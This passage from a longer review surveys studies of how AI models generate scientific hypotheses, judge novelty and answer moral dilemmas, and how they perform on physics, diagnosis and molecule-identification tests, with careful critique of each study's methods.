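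The rule against changing the method made the comparison fair, but it removed a normal part of research. Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with. In one of their cases, researchers wanted a program to describe tables in words after seeing only a few hundred examples. At first, the program easily learned to copy facts from a table but not to write fluently, so the researchers replaced the part that did the writing with a pre-trained language model and kept the rest. The execution study tested ideas as first written, so it ruled out changes by which a good researcher might have rescued some of them, whoever had proposed them.

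### A survey of thousands of scientists

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026; posted in June, last revised in December) covered biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The study started with 121,640 preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the authors' hypotheses from each preprint and, separately, the puzzle that the paper addressed and its background. Each of 26 models then saw only the puzzle and background, and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

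Bao and colleagues sent the authors five of these hypotheses about their own puzzle. The 6,749 scientists who took part, about 6% of those invited, supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. In each set, a scientist rated one hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. Few people could know these puzzles better than these scientists, but they also knew that AI had written the hypotheses, so the ratings may partly reflect their views of AI.

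The results would mean little if the models had already seen the authors' hypotheses. Bao and colleagues took several precautions:

- They left out arXiv, a preprint server whose papers are common in training data. When they searched a sample of one open training dataset for text from the papers they did use, they found only four matching paragraphs, all made up of common phrases.
- They discarded any puzzle or background containing a sentence too similar to the authors' hypothesis. They set the threshold so that it caught 95% of 20,000 paraphrased hypotheses.
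- Two people checked 300 of the puzzles with their backgrounds. One judged that 92% revealed nothing about the direction of the authors' hypothesis, and the other put the figure at 82%. They disagreed mainly about questions such as how to clear certain tumour cells after chemotherapy, which reveal the goal but not the means.

Some leaks into training data are still possible, especially for commercial models that keep that data secret. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and each had one attempt with no chance to revise.

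### Models rarely predict that nothing will happen

Bao and colleagues counted how often people and models proposed null hypotheses, like the prediction of no violet in the salt example. They counted only cases in which the author or model expected no effect, and excluded the formal "no difference" statement that accompanies many statistical tests.

In one example, the human authors and two models gave different but sensible hypotheses about how the political mix of people's social media feeds over six months relates to their feelings about the opposing party. Only the human authors predicted that changing the mix would make no difference, reasoning that partisan hostility rests on stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more of the other side would make people warmer towards it. The reasoning model o3 predicted this for weak partisans and the opposite for strong ones.

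People proposed at least one null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers. Every model did so less often, including one that could search the web, and nearly all did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the 26 models did. Giving the models the paper's introduction instead of a summary made no consistent difference.

The gap is consistent but small in absolute terms, at around four to eight papers in a thousand. The scientists also had an advantage, since they wrote their papers after doing the research and may have stated a null hypothesis partly because of what they found. The prompt asked the models for "publishable" and "novel" hypotheses, and because journals publish few null results, this instruction favors hypotheses that predict an effect. Bao and colleagues doubt that better prompts would solve the problem, but the evidence they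 cite is about model judges that kept giving middling scores when told to use the extremes. Explicitly asking the models to consider that there is no effect would be easy, and would better test whether they can.

Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned the habit from a scientific literature with few null results. Such results may now be getting rarer. Among 39 million papers in medicine and social science, the share of abstracts with a null statement had been rising, but it fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This is only a correlation, and an abstract seldom shows whether the authors predicted a null result or merely found one.

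### How varied the ideas are

Ideas that look good individually can still be very similar to one another. The program in the 2024 study generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct. Bao and colleagues measured variety by converting each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how widely the hypotheses were spread. Models without a chain of thought tended to propose similar hypotheses. Reasoning models proposed more varied ones, and the spread did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses.

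Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, studied the kinds of ideas that models propose. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified a handful of earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed a new idea. Another model then sorted both the human and machine ideas by the research gap they aimed to fill and the method they used.

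Many of the models' ideas were proposals to join two lines of work described as disconnected. Between 47% and 64% of their ideas started from such a gap, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones. People more often proposed replacing one faulty part of an existing method. Even so, the ideas of Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human ideas for identifying a precise problem.

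The task may have encouraged the models to combine ideas, since they received several papers and were asked to find gaps across them. However, Chen and colleagues found the same tendency with other prompts. Their human ideas had also survived experiments and peer review, whereas the models' ideas were first attempts. People's first attempts might include simple combinations more often than their published papers do.

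The two studies seem to disagree about how reasoning affects the variety of ideas. When Chen and colleagues turned on chain of thought in two models, the ideas became less varied. The share that started from a disconnected literature rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This comparison is cleaner because each model produced ideas both with and without chain of thought, while Bao and colleagues compared different models that may also differ in size and training. Both results could still be right, because a set of hypotheses can range widely in content even if most of them are constructed in the same way.

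### What makes scientists want to pursue an idea

Bao and colleagues also estimated how a scientist's willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended on the other ratings. With each rating measured from that scientist's own average, and other things equal, the result was roughly:

willingness = 0.31 × probability + 0.13 × feasibility + 0.12 × novelty

If a scientist rates one hypothesis two points higher than another for novelty but two points lower for probability, the formula gives 0.24 − 0.62 = −0.38. The scientist will therefore tend to prefer the more probable hypothesis. Models that seldom predict null results and scientists who prefer probable ideas could together steer research towards what people already expect.

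Similarity to the scientist's own hypotheses was the strongest single predictor of willingness. Scientists rated similar ideas as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. This may be favouritism, or it may be good judgement, because the scientists had spent months on the puzzle and had reasons for their own hypotheses. The survey cannot separate these explanations, so a high rating may reflect an idea's quality or only its resemblance to the rater's own.

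Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to pursue the models' hypotheses, even though both groups rated their quality about the same. Something other than quality must therefore explain their reluctance, perhaps a lack of time or a dislike of AI. The survey also measured only stated willingness. Nobody checked whether the scientists started the projects, and the execution study shows how much opinions can change after a hundred hours of work.

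Ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability were all lowest in social science. Bao and colleagues suggest this may be because social scientists work in competing theoretical traditions, so a hypothesis that makes sense in one may look wrong to a rater from another. Social scientists may also be harsher raters. A shortage of training text is an unlikely reason, because the wording of the social science puzzles was more common in a sample of training data than the wording of the biology or chemistry puzzles.

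Another system did much better in one part of social science. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), experts rated 88% of the system's hypotheses about persuasion as strongly or moderately novel, and in 76% of their assessments they recommended pursuing the hypothesis as a serious project. The system refined its hypotheses repeatedly, while the models in the larger survey had one attempt, which may explain some of the difference. But the 76% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same experts would recommend a colleague's hypothesis.

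None of these ratings can show that a hypothesis is true. A model that always proposed what most experts already believed would get high ratings for probability but would be wrong wherever the experts were. To find out whether models can pick the true hypothesis, experimenters need tests to which they already know the answer.

### Models as judges of novelty

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so many researchers use models to rate ideas instead. In the 2024 study, the best of five model judges agreed with the reviewers' ranking 53.3% of the time and the worst 43.3%, while guessing would give 50%.

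Bao and colleagues tested three newer judges, whose ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with experts' ratings. A correlation of 0.35 means that a judge's scores account for about 12% of the variation in the experts' scores (0.35² ≈ 0.12). The judges scored most hypotheses in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists readily used both ends. In a separate test on 5,000 puzzles, the judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' hypotheses 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Ratings of feasibility and probability did not differ significantly between the two sets of hypotheses.

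The judges may still have been right, as the human reviewers in 2024 had also found a model's ideas more novel. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared model judges with experts on the same material. The researchers reconstructed the research questions behind 746 well-cited computer science papers and had models write new questions from the same background. Model judges rated the models' questions as highly novel, and preferred them even more strongly when they saw them next to the papers' original questions. Experts preferred the original questions and found many of the models' questions too narrow, for example because they stayed close to a single earlier paper. The judges could detect at least some of this problem, since their results came closer to the experts' view when the researchers asked them specifically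 about narrowness.

The experts in this study and those in 2024 reached opposite conclusions, but they compared the models' ideas with different human work, and the result depends a good deal on which human ideas are used. In 2024, researchers had written the human ideas within ten days, mostly from scratch. Sinhahajari and colleagues used questions that had already led to successful papers.

Bao and colleagues then trained a judge of their own from Qwen3-14B, a small model by current standards. They gave it pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The model assigns each hypothesis a score, and for each pair the training penalty is:

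−log σ(Δ − λm)

Here Δ is the model's score for the hypothesis the scientist preferred minus its score for the other, m is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, λ sets how much that gap matters, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as Δ grows, so the model learns to score the preferred hypothesis higher, and by a wider margin when the scientist's ratings were further apart.

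In 69% of new pairs, the version for biology picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated as more novel. It was right 62% of the time for feasibility and 67% for probability. The strongest of the three general judges, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, was right 43% of the time for novelty when it scored each hypothesis separately, apparently because it often gave both similar scores. It was right 61% of the time when asked directly which was more novel, but the general judges' answers to such questions changed with the order of the hypotheses and the wording. Two independent reviewers of conference papers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time, but this is a rough comparison because they are judging finished papers.

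A small model did much better after training on the ratings of a few thousand scientists, so the general judges probably rated ideas poorly more because they lacked suitable training than because they lacked the capacity to judge. It is less clear what the small model learned. It was given each scientist's own hypothesis, and scientists rate ideas like their own as less novel, so it could get some pairs right just by measuring how closely each idea resembled that hypothesis. Even a perfect version would only predict experts' preferences, including mistaken ones, and Bao and colleagues expect it to need retraining as standards in each field change.

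## Moral answers compared with those of the public and of philosophers

Few experiments can settle a moral question, so researchers have relied heavily on people's judgement of models' advice. Some researchers asked the public to choose between a model's answer and a person's, and others had philosophers list what a good answer should contain. Models did well when the public chose, but seemed to do much worse against the philosophers' lists.

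### Blind comparisons with students and a columnist

Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its moral remarks from a person's. A machine could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers, so they also proposed a comparative version in which the judge says which answer is more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions on GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*.

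The researchers used ten short descriptions of bad behaviour. Five acts broke moral rules, such as a robbery at gunpoint, and five broke only conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In an introductory philosophy course, 68 students explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong, and raters picked the best explanation for each act. GPT-4 got the same prompt with a limit of 600 characters, and the researchers kept its first answer. 286 US adults compared the student's and GPT-4's answers for each act without knowing that a computer had written half of them. Only seven guessed that some of the answers were not written by humans.

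For each pair, participants answered ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more. On each question, a participant who always chose GPT-4 scored −10 and one who always chose the student scored +10. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and agreement, and −1 for trustworthiness, virtue, fairness and being a better person. It was 0 for compassion, emotion and bias. Someone who agreed with GPT-4 on six pairs and with the student on four would score −2, so the typical preference for GPT-4 was mild.

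The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair, and 80% of them identified the computer's answer more than half the time. So GPT-4 failed the ordinary test, though it had passed the comparative one.

In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Zhu and Lazar describe this as rivalling an expert in *perceived* moral expertise, which is the most that public ratings can show.

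### Why people may prefer an answer

GPT-4's answers were 25% longer than the students' on average (405 characters against 324). When participants explained how they had recognised the computer, 70% mentioned length and 70% mentioned word choice. Readers may take a longer, more formal answer for a more thoughtful one. Aharoni and colleagues point out that style and content are hard to separate, because people use word choice to work out what a writer means.

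Confidence may have helped GPT-4 too. Almost all of its answers began with a phrase like "In my opinion", and the researchers deleted such phrases from both sets of answers to keep people focused on the content. This probably made GPT-4 sound more confident than it originally had. Displays of confidence also make a model seem more human-like, particularly when it gives moral advice, according to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*.

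Some people may have preferred GPT-4's answers for good reasons. In the robbery case, the student called the victim "hard-working", although nothing in the description supports this, while GPT-4 mentioned the victim's right to safety. But armed robbery is obviously wrong, so a preference between two explanations of why it is wrong gives little evidence about which writer would handle a hard case better. The participants were rather unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

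### Finding the relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Kilov and colleagues asked more specific questions about harder cases. Each respondent listed up to five morally relevant features of a vignette, gave them weights adding up to 100, explained why they mattered, recommended an action and said what further information would help. Members of the public then compared pairs of responses on each of these five tasks.

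In the first experiment, six models and a group of lay people responded to 12 published vignettes, including the well-known story of Heinz, who cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife. The 590 assessors saw each model's first response to a vignette. For the lay people, they saw the best of four to six responses, picked by the researchers, so the models were compared with better-than-typical answers from the public.

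The researchers analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each respondent a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

probability that an assessor prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, on a scale where the lay people score 0, so assessors would prefer its list to a lay person's about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five abilities.

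For the second experiment, the researchers wanted stories that were new to the models and in which the morally relevant facts were not obvious. They took cases from an unpublished collection, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words, and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In one story, Ethan visits a home to decide whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. It has recently rained, a train passes, and Ethan is tall. Boxes cover the floor, and the family's three children are thin and wear clothes with holes in them. Ethan rejects the home, and the respondent must say what he should do next. The word "neglect" never appears, so the respondent has to notice that the children may need more help than the cat.

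The table counts the models, out of six, that differed significantly from the lay people.

| Ability | Published vignettes | New vignettes with clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighting the features | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons for them | 1 better | no difference |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | 1 better | no difference |
| Noticing missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

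Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results changed the most. Assessors would prefer its list of features to the lay person's 53% of the time for the published vignettes and 41% of the time for the new ones. Kilov and colleagues conclude that tests using ordinary vignettes overestimate models' moral reasoning.

This is plausible, but clutter was not the only change. The published vignettes may have been in the models' training data and the new ones were not, so familiarity could explain some of the difference. Adding clutter to the published vignettes would help separate the two explanations. The result also depends on only 12 stories per experiment. Even with clutter, three of the six models did no worse than the lay people at finding the relevant features.

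The second experiment included professional philosophers, who did no better than the lay people on any ability. Perhaps their training adds little to short answers about everyday problems, or perhaps the assessors, who were not philosophers, could not recognise what it adds. The assessors did not agree strongly with one another. On average, 72% to 73% of them chose the more popular response in a pair, but with about ten assessors per pair, random choices would produce a majority of about 62%.

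### Scoring answers against philosophers' rubrics

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) relied on experts instead of the public. They recruited 53 moral philosophy experts, most with doctorates, to write rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. In about 59% of the dilemmas, the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to decide what to do itself. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed it. The experts weighted each criterion from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically harmful one.

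In one dilemma, a team is close to a Himalayan summit where it could collect valuable medical data. Alex, the strongest climber, is slightly confused and slow to react, which may be altitude sickness. Maya, the team's physiologist, wants to go on. An answer earns credit for each good point it makes and each bad one it avoids:

score = 100 × (weight of good points made + weight of bad points avoided) / total weight

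Suppose the rubric had only four of its criteria: reaching a clear conclusion (+3), realising that the others may be in danger if even the strongest climber is ill (+3), mentioning the risk to the team's funding (+2), and recommending that the team leave Alex behind with Maya (−3). An answer that clearly advises everyone to turn back and mentions the funding, but overlooks the danger to the others, earns 3 points for its conclusion, 2 for mentioning the funding, and 3 for not recommending that the team leave Alex behind. That is 8 of the 11 available points, or 73%.

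OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b judges whether an answer meets each criterion, yes or no. To check its judgments, the researchers had two experts mark the same answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with one expert was 77, and the two experts' agreement with each other was 75. The model was therefore about as good as a second expert, although the two experts disagreed fairly often.

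Chiu and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on half of the dilemmas. Final answers scored 72.3 on average, while the chains of thought scored only 55.0. The answers did best at avoiding harmful advice (85%) and worst at explaining how different considerations fit together (65%). Smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same developer, and the scores had little to do with results on maths and programming tests. The researchers had expected larger models, and models better at maths and programming, to score higher.

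The low scores for chains of thought, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36 compared with 74 for its answer, are hard to interpret. Developers of closed models usually release only a summary of the chain of thought, which may leave out points the model considered.

Length is a problem here as well, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Chiu and colleagues therefore also calculated a score per 1,000 characters. This correction is severe, since an answer half as long that makes the same points gets twice the score. Claude Sonnet 4's answers came last of the 14 without the correction and first with it. Because the ranking depends so much on how length is treated, it is weak evidence of which model reasons best.

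A score of 72 also looks better when compared with the experts' own scores. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote essays of about 500 words meant to show how a trained philosopher reasons. With the same judge and scoring rule, these essays averaged 53, and essays by other experts defending the opposite conclusions averaged 55. The comparison is rough, because the essays were shorter than most of the models' answers and the first group of experts had to argue for conclusions that the researchers had assigned at random. But it suggests that even a good philosopher's answer will miss many of the criteria, and that a model's low score is weak evidence of poor moral reasoning.

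### When models write the rubrics

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar argued that the benchmark had underestimated the models because asking for open-ended answers did not bring out everything the models knew, and because the human rubrics did not credit some reasonable answers. Lazar had also worked on the more sceptical study with the cluttered vignettes.

They first gave each model the philosophers' task of writing a rubric for each of 100 dilemmas. For each criterion in the human rubric, GPT-oss-120b judged whether the model's rubric made the same underlying point. The table compares the share of the human rubric that each model captured with the score for its open-ended answers. The last four models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (weights).

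| Model | Human rubric captured, % | Score for open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models had learned most of the considerations that philosophers thought important, even when their answers left some out. A good answer does not have to mention everything that could matter, so leaving out a minor consideration is not necessarily a mistake.

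Zhu and Lazar next looked for considerations that appeared in only one of the two rubrics. They counted a criterion as unique if it had no close match in the other rubric on a measure of similarity in meaning and GPT-5.4 independently judged it unique. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, the models' rubrics had 2.26 times as many unique criteria as the humans' (5,748 versus 2,542). They had deliberately chosen dilemmas in which the human rubrics seemed to have the most unique content.

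One of these dilemmas concerns a music journalist who must decide whether to write a tribute to a band after credible allegations against its singer. Only the human rubric included the points that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist might write the tribute anyway. Only GPT-5.4's rubric included the point that the journalist, a lifelong fan, might be biased. All of these points are sensible, so neither rubric was complete.

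Finally, Zhu and Lazar examined the wording of the human criteria. In one case, a student wants to keep a German shepherd in a college room. The human criterion required an answer that "honestly assesses" whether a small room is "suitable and humane" for the dog. GPT-5.4's criterion required the answer to consider the dog's welfare and whether college life would suit it. The judge decided that the same answer failed the human criterion but met the model's. Across 5,181 similar pairs of criteria, answers met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the models'.

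The benchmark's instructions had required the experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 human-written criteria against this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes. Together they rewrote 44% of the criteria. For example, one criterion required an answer to mention that making a habit of ignoring a therapist's advice sets a bad precedent. The new version required the answer to consider the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating. With the rewritten rubrics, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

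### Whether the reply makes the test too easy

The small models' results are a problem for the optimistic interpretation. LLaMA 3.1 8B captured more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its open-ended answers scored 18 points lower. Even a small model may have learned most of what philosophers consider relevant, but since a model with 3 billion parameters can capture 81% of a rubric, listing considerations may just be easy. In the Himalayan case, it is easier to list Alex's health, the medical data and the team's funding than to decide how much risk to Alex the data could justify.

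A model's list may also match the human rubric easily, because one general criterion, such as considering the effects on everyone involved, could match several more specific human ones. Comparing each human rubric with a model's rubric for a *different* dilemma would help to show how much of the 81% comes from such general criteria.

Much of the models' surplus of unique considerations consists of advice about how to reason, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that philosophers may not count such advice as moral considerations. Without the criteria they labelled mainly as practical wisdom and framing or as epistemic humility (recognising the limits of one's knowledge), the models have 2,360 unique criteria and the humans 1,715, which lowers the ratio from 2.26 to about 1.4. On consequences, harms and benefits, the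 humans had slightly more unique criteria than the models, 917 against 878.

GPT-5.4 had the largest surplus, with 4.4 times as many unique criteria as the humans. It also judged which criteria were unique, so it may have favoured its own. Its unusually long rubrics could also have contributed, with about 36 criteria per dilemma compared with 23 for the humans. But length cannot explain the whole surplus, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's rubrics were about as long as the humans' and still had 1.6 times as many unique criteria.

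The results also depend heavily on the method of comparison. Zhu and Lazar counted two criteria as a match if the similarity measure scored them 0.70 or more. By this measure alone, 46.5% of the human considerations across all 500 dilemmas had no match in the models' rubrics, whereas the model judge found that frontier models missed only 11% to 16% of the human content. The similarity measure can miss a match when two criteria express the same idea in different words, and a lenient judge can count a vague resemblance as a match. Philosophers could resolve much of this discrepancy by checking a sample of the matches by hand.

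The original instructions asked for criteria that were general enough to fit most good answers but also highly specific to the case. Zhu and Lazar enforced only the first requirement, so their rewriting could be expected to raise scores. The share of criteria that count as too narrow also depends on the judge. Three models from different companies checked a sample of the human criteria and unanimously rejected 24% as too narrow, well below the 44% that Zhu and Lazar rewrote. The models unanimously rejected only 6% of the model-written criteria. This supports the claim that the human rubrics were often too narrow, unless all three models are biased toward model-written text.

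With the rewritten rubrics, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Both may reason well about these dilemmas, or the new criteria may be so easy to meet that they no longer separate good answers from mediocre ones. Chiu and colleagues had experts deliberately write poor and average essays as well as good ones, and the original rubrics distinguished between them. Scoring the same essays with the rewritten rubrics would directly test whether the new criteria also distinguish between them.

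The reply makes a good case that frontier models can identify most of the considerations that philosophers list, and that narrow criteria lowered their scores, but a weaker case that the models weigh those considerations well. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that rubrics cannot properly test whether a recommendation follows from the weighing. They also say that nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a person's without human answers to the same dilemmas. The 30 pairs of expert essays are a small start on such a comparison, and the models did well in it.

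### Verdicts and the missing answer key

Most moral tests do not examine the models' reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), by Aaron Snoswell, Daniel Kilov and Seth Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate models' moral abilities and criticises the field's emphasis on verdicts. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes one study that tested 52 models on dilemmas for self-driving cars, and another that tested seven models on more than 10,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

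Tests of language models' moral answers often treat the majority's verdict as the right answer. Kilov and colleagues compare this with judging a system's mathematical ability by how well it predicts people's answers to maths questions. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would be bad at maths, because it would repeat common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

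Ethics has no agreed ground truth that could show the public to be wrong, as a proof can in mathematics. Snoswell and colleagues identify this lack as a basic difficulty for the whole field. Replacing verdicts with rubrics only partly avoids the problem, because someone still has to decide which considerations belong in the rubric and how much each one counts. Chiu and colleagues had a second expert review every rubric, but two experts trained in the same tradition may share the same blind spots.

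Some objective tests are possible even without an agreed verdict. The experts who wrote essays for opposite conclusions got almost the same average score, which suggests that a rubric can reward careful reasoning whichever conclusion it supports. People who disagree about whether the climbers should turn back can still agree that the colour of their tents shouldn't affect the answer.

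## Scientific tests with known answers

Much of science has agreed answers that a model can be tested against, which ethics lacks. Experimenters can give a model a solved problem, withhold the solution and see whether the model finds it. Polished writing doesn't raise the score on such a test, but memorized answers and shortcuts may raise it a lot. More careful tests therefore use problems missing from the training data, or check how the model reached its answer.

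### Unpublished calculations in physics

The 50 physics problems that GPT-6 Astra almost completely solved came from experts. Chandra and colleagues asked them for questions from current research whose answers were easy to check but impossible to guess or look up. Contributors often changed a calculation from one of their own recent papers. For example, one paper dealt with black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem asked for the Page time in four dimensions. The Page time is roughly the moment when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops rising. A solver had to find the paper, rework its equations and solve them numerically, which took one of the paper's authors about a day.

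Because the dimension was changed, copying the paper's formulas gives a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper and copied its five-dimensional formulas, while GPT-6 Astra adapted them correctly. Each agent tried all 50 problems once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
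| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each condition was run only once, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance. Web search had only a small effect, from which Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature, including formulas that a human expert would have to look up. The models could not have memorised the answers to the problems unless some had leaked, which the researchers cannot rule out because some contributors had used AI tools on their problems.

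The marking provides some evidence that Astra did not copy leaked solutions. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of those answers proved right. An agent that had copied a leaked solution would probably have copied its error too. Faulty answer keys also affect other tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-graded leading physics benchmarks found broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

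No agent solved the remaining problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. The problem also used some terms loosely. Researchers often face imprecise data like this, but one unsolved problem cannot show whether agents are generally bad at working backwards.

The test is also limited because it marks only final numbers, on problems that Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research. *PHYRD* (2026), a collection of 106 theoretical physics problems, also examines derivations, since a correct number can come from an invalid argument. Some of the remaining failures on those problems are missing arguments rather than algebra mistakes. Chandra and colleagues also have the impression, which they did not measure, that agents are bad at replacing a problem that is too hard with a simpler, equally interesting one.

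### Finding a diagnosis

A doctor who infers a disease from symptoms is using abduction, and has to choose the questions and tests that will best separate the possible diseases. Exam questions usually list all the findings at once, so they don't assess this skill. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 Microsoft preprint, assesses it by turning 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI system reads a short summary and must ask for everything else. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. The researchers also count the cost of visits and tests, so ordering every test is a poor strategy.

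Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a scaffold that can run on different models. It simulates a panel of physicians who propose competing diagnoses and choose the next test. Microsoft published the results in Science in October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. Physicians without such help scored 22%, according to Park's report for the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

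The system had no list of candidate diseases, so it had to come up with the right explanation as well as choose it. This makes the result better evidence of abduction than a high score on a multiple-choice exam. The size of the lead is less informative. The physicians were generalists, and Park repeats an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals send cases this hard to specialists or teams. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the lead there is 33 percentage points instead of 47. The journal also prints its cases with their diagnoses, so some of them may have been in a model's training data. Microsoft has begun a study at a Boston hospital with real patients, who may answer questions less precisely than the gatekeeper.

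### Identifying molecules

Models can be good at one scientific task and bad at a related one. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) divided research projects into 43 typical tasks and collected 1,125 questions about them. GPT-5 scored 0.85 out of 1 for planning a synthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to simpler ingredients. It scored only 0.23 for identifying a molecule from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. The spectrum has a peak for each chemically distinct hydrogen or carbon atom, at a position that depends on the atoms around it, and the proposed structure must explain all the peaks at once.

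Later models have done much better on other sets of molecules, but their scores vary with the conditions. *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* (Kamber, 2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, tested Claude Opus 4.7 on fifteen molecules from recent preprints. Given a list of NMR peaks and a precise mass, the model identified the eight simpler molecules on all three attempts. For the seven more complex ones, Kamber also provided the starting material of the reaction, which is a substantial hint. The model identified four of these on all three attempts and the other three on two of the three.

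Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem*, gave models raw instrument files instead of tidy lists of peaks. On 15 other molecules, Claude Opus 4.7 got 24% right with a general coding scaffold, while graduate students had averaged 67%. An agent built on another model, Kimi K2.6, reached 71% with tools that cleaned the data and checked each candidate against it. On 34 drug-like molecules, the same agent got about 20%. The scoring was stricter than Kamber's, because answers had to include the correct arrangement of atoms in space. A low score in this kind of test may therefore reflect trouble with the files or the scaffold as much as weak chemistry.

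Asher, Stienstra and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools*, tried to separate memory from reasoning. They used mass spectrometry, which breaks a molecule into fragments and measures their masses. Fifty of their compounds had at least 100 linked records in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and fifty had none. They matched the two groups on features such as mass, number of fragments and type of instrument. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 identified 26 of the well-documented compounds and one of the compounds with no records.

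The best specialised program identified 32% of the undocumented compounds, so the spectra contained enough information to identify many of them. The specialised programs' accuracy fell by a factor of two to four on undocumented compounds, while Claude's fell by a factor of 26. Most of Claude's success without tools therefore looks like recognition of compounds it had read about.

The results changed when Claude could choose from structures that a specialised program had proposed. With the best program, it identified 38% of the undocumented compounds. When the true structure was among the candidates, Claude ranked it first 67% to 95% of the time, depending on the program. It is unlikely to have relied on memory, because almost nobody had written about the compounds. Claude seems to have been much better at judging explanations than at thinking of them, at least on this task. However, it identified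 only three more compounds than the best program did alone, and the researchers all work for the company that developed that program.

### From single questions to whole projects

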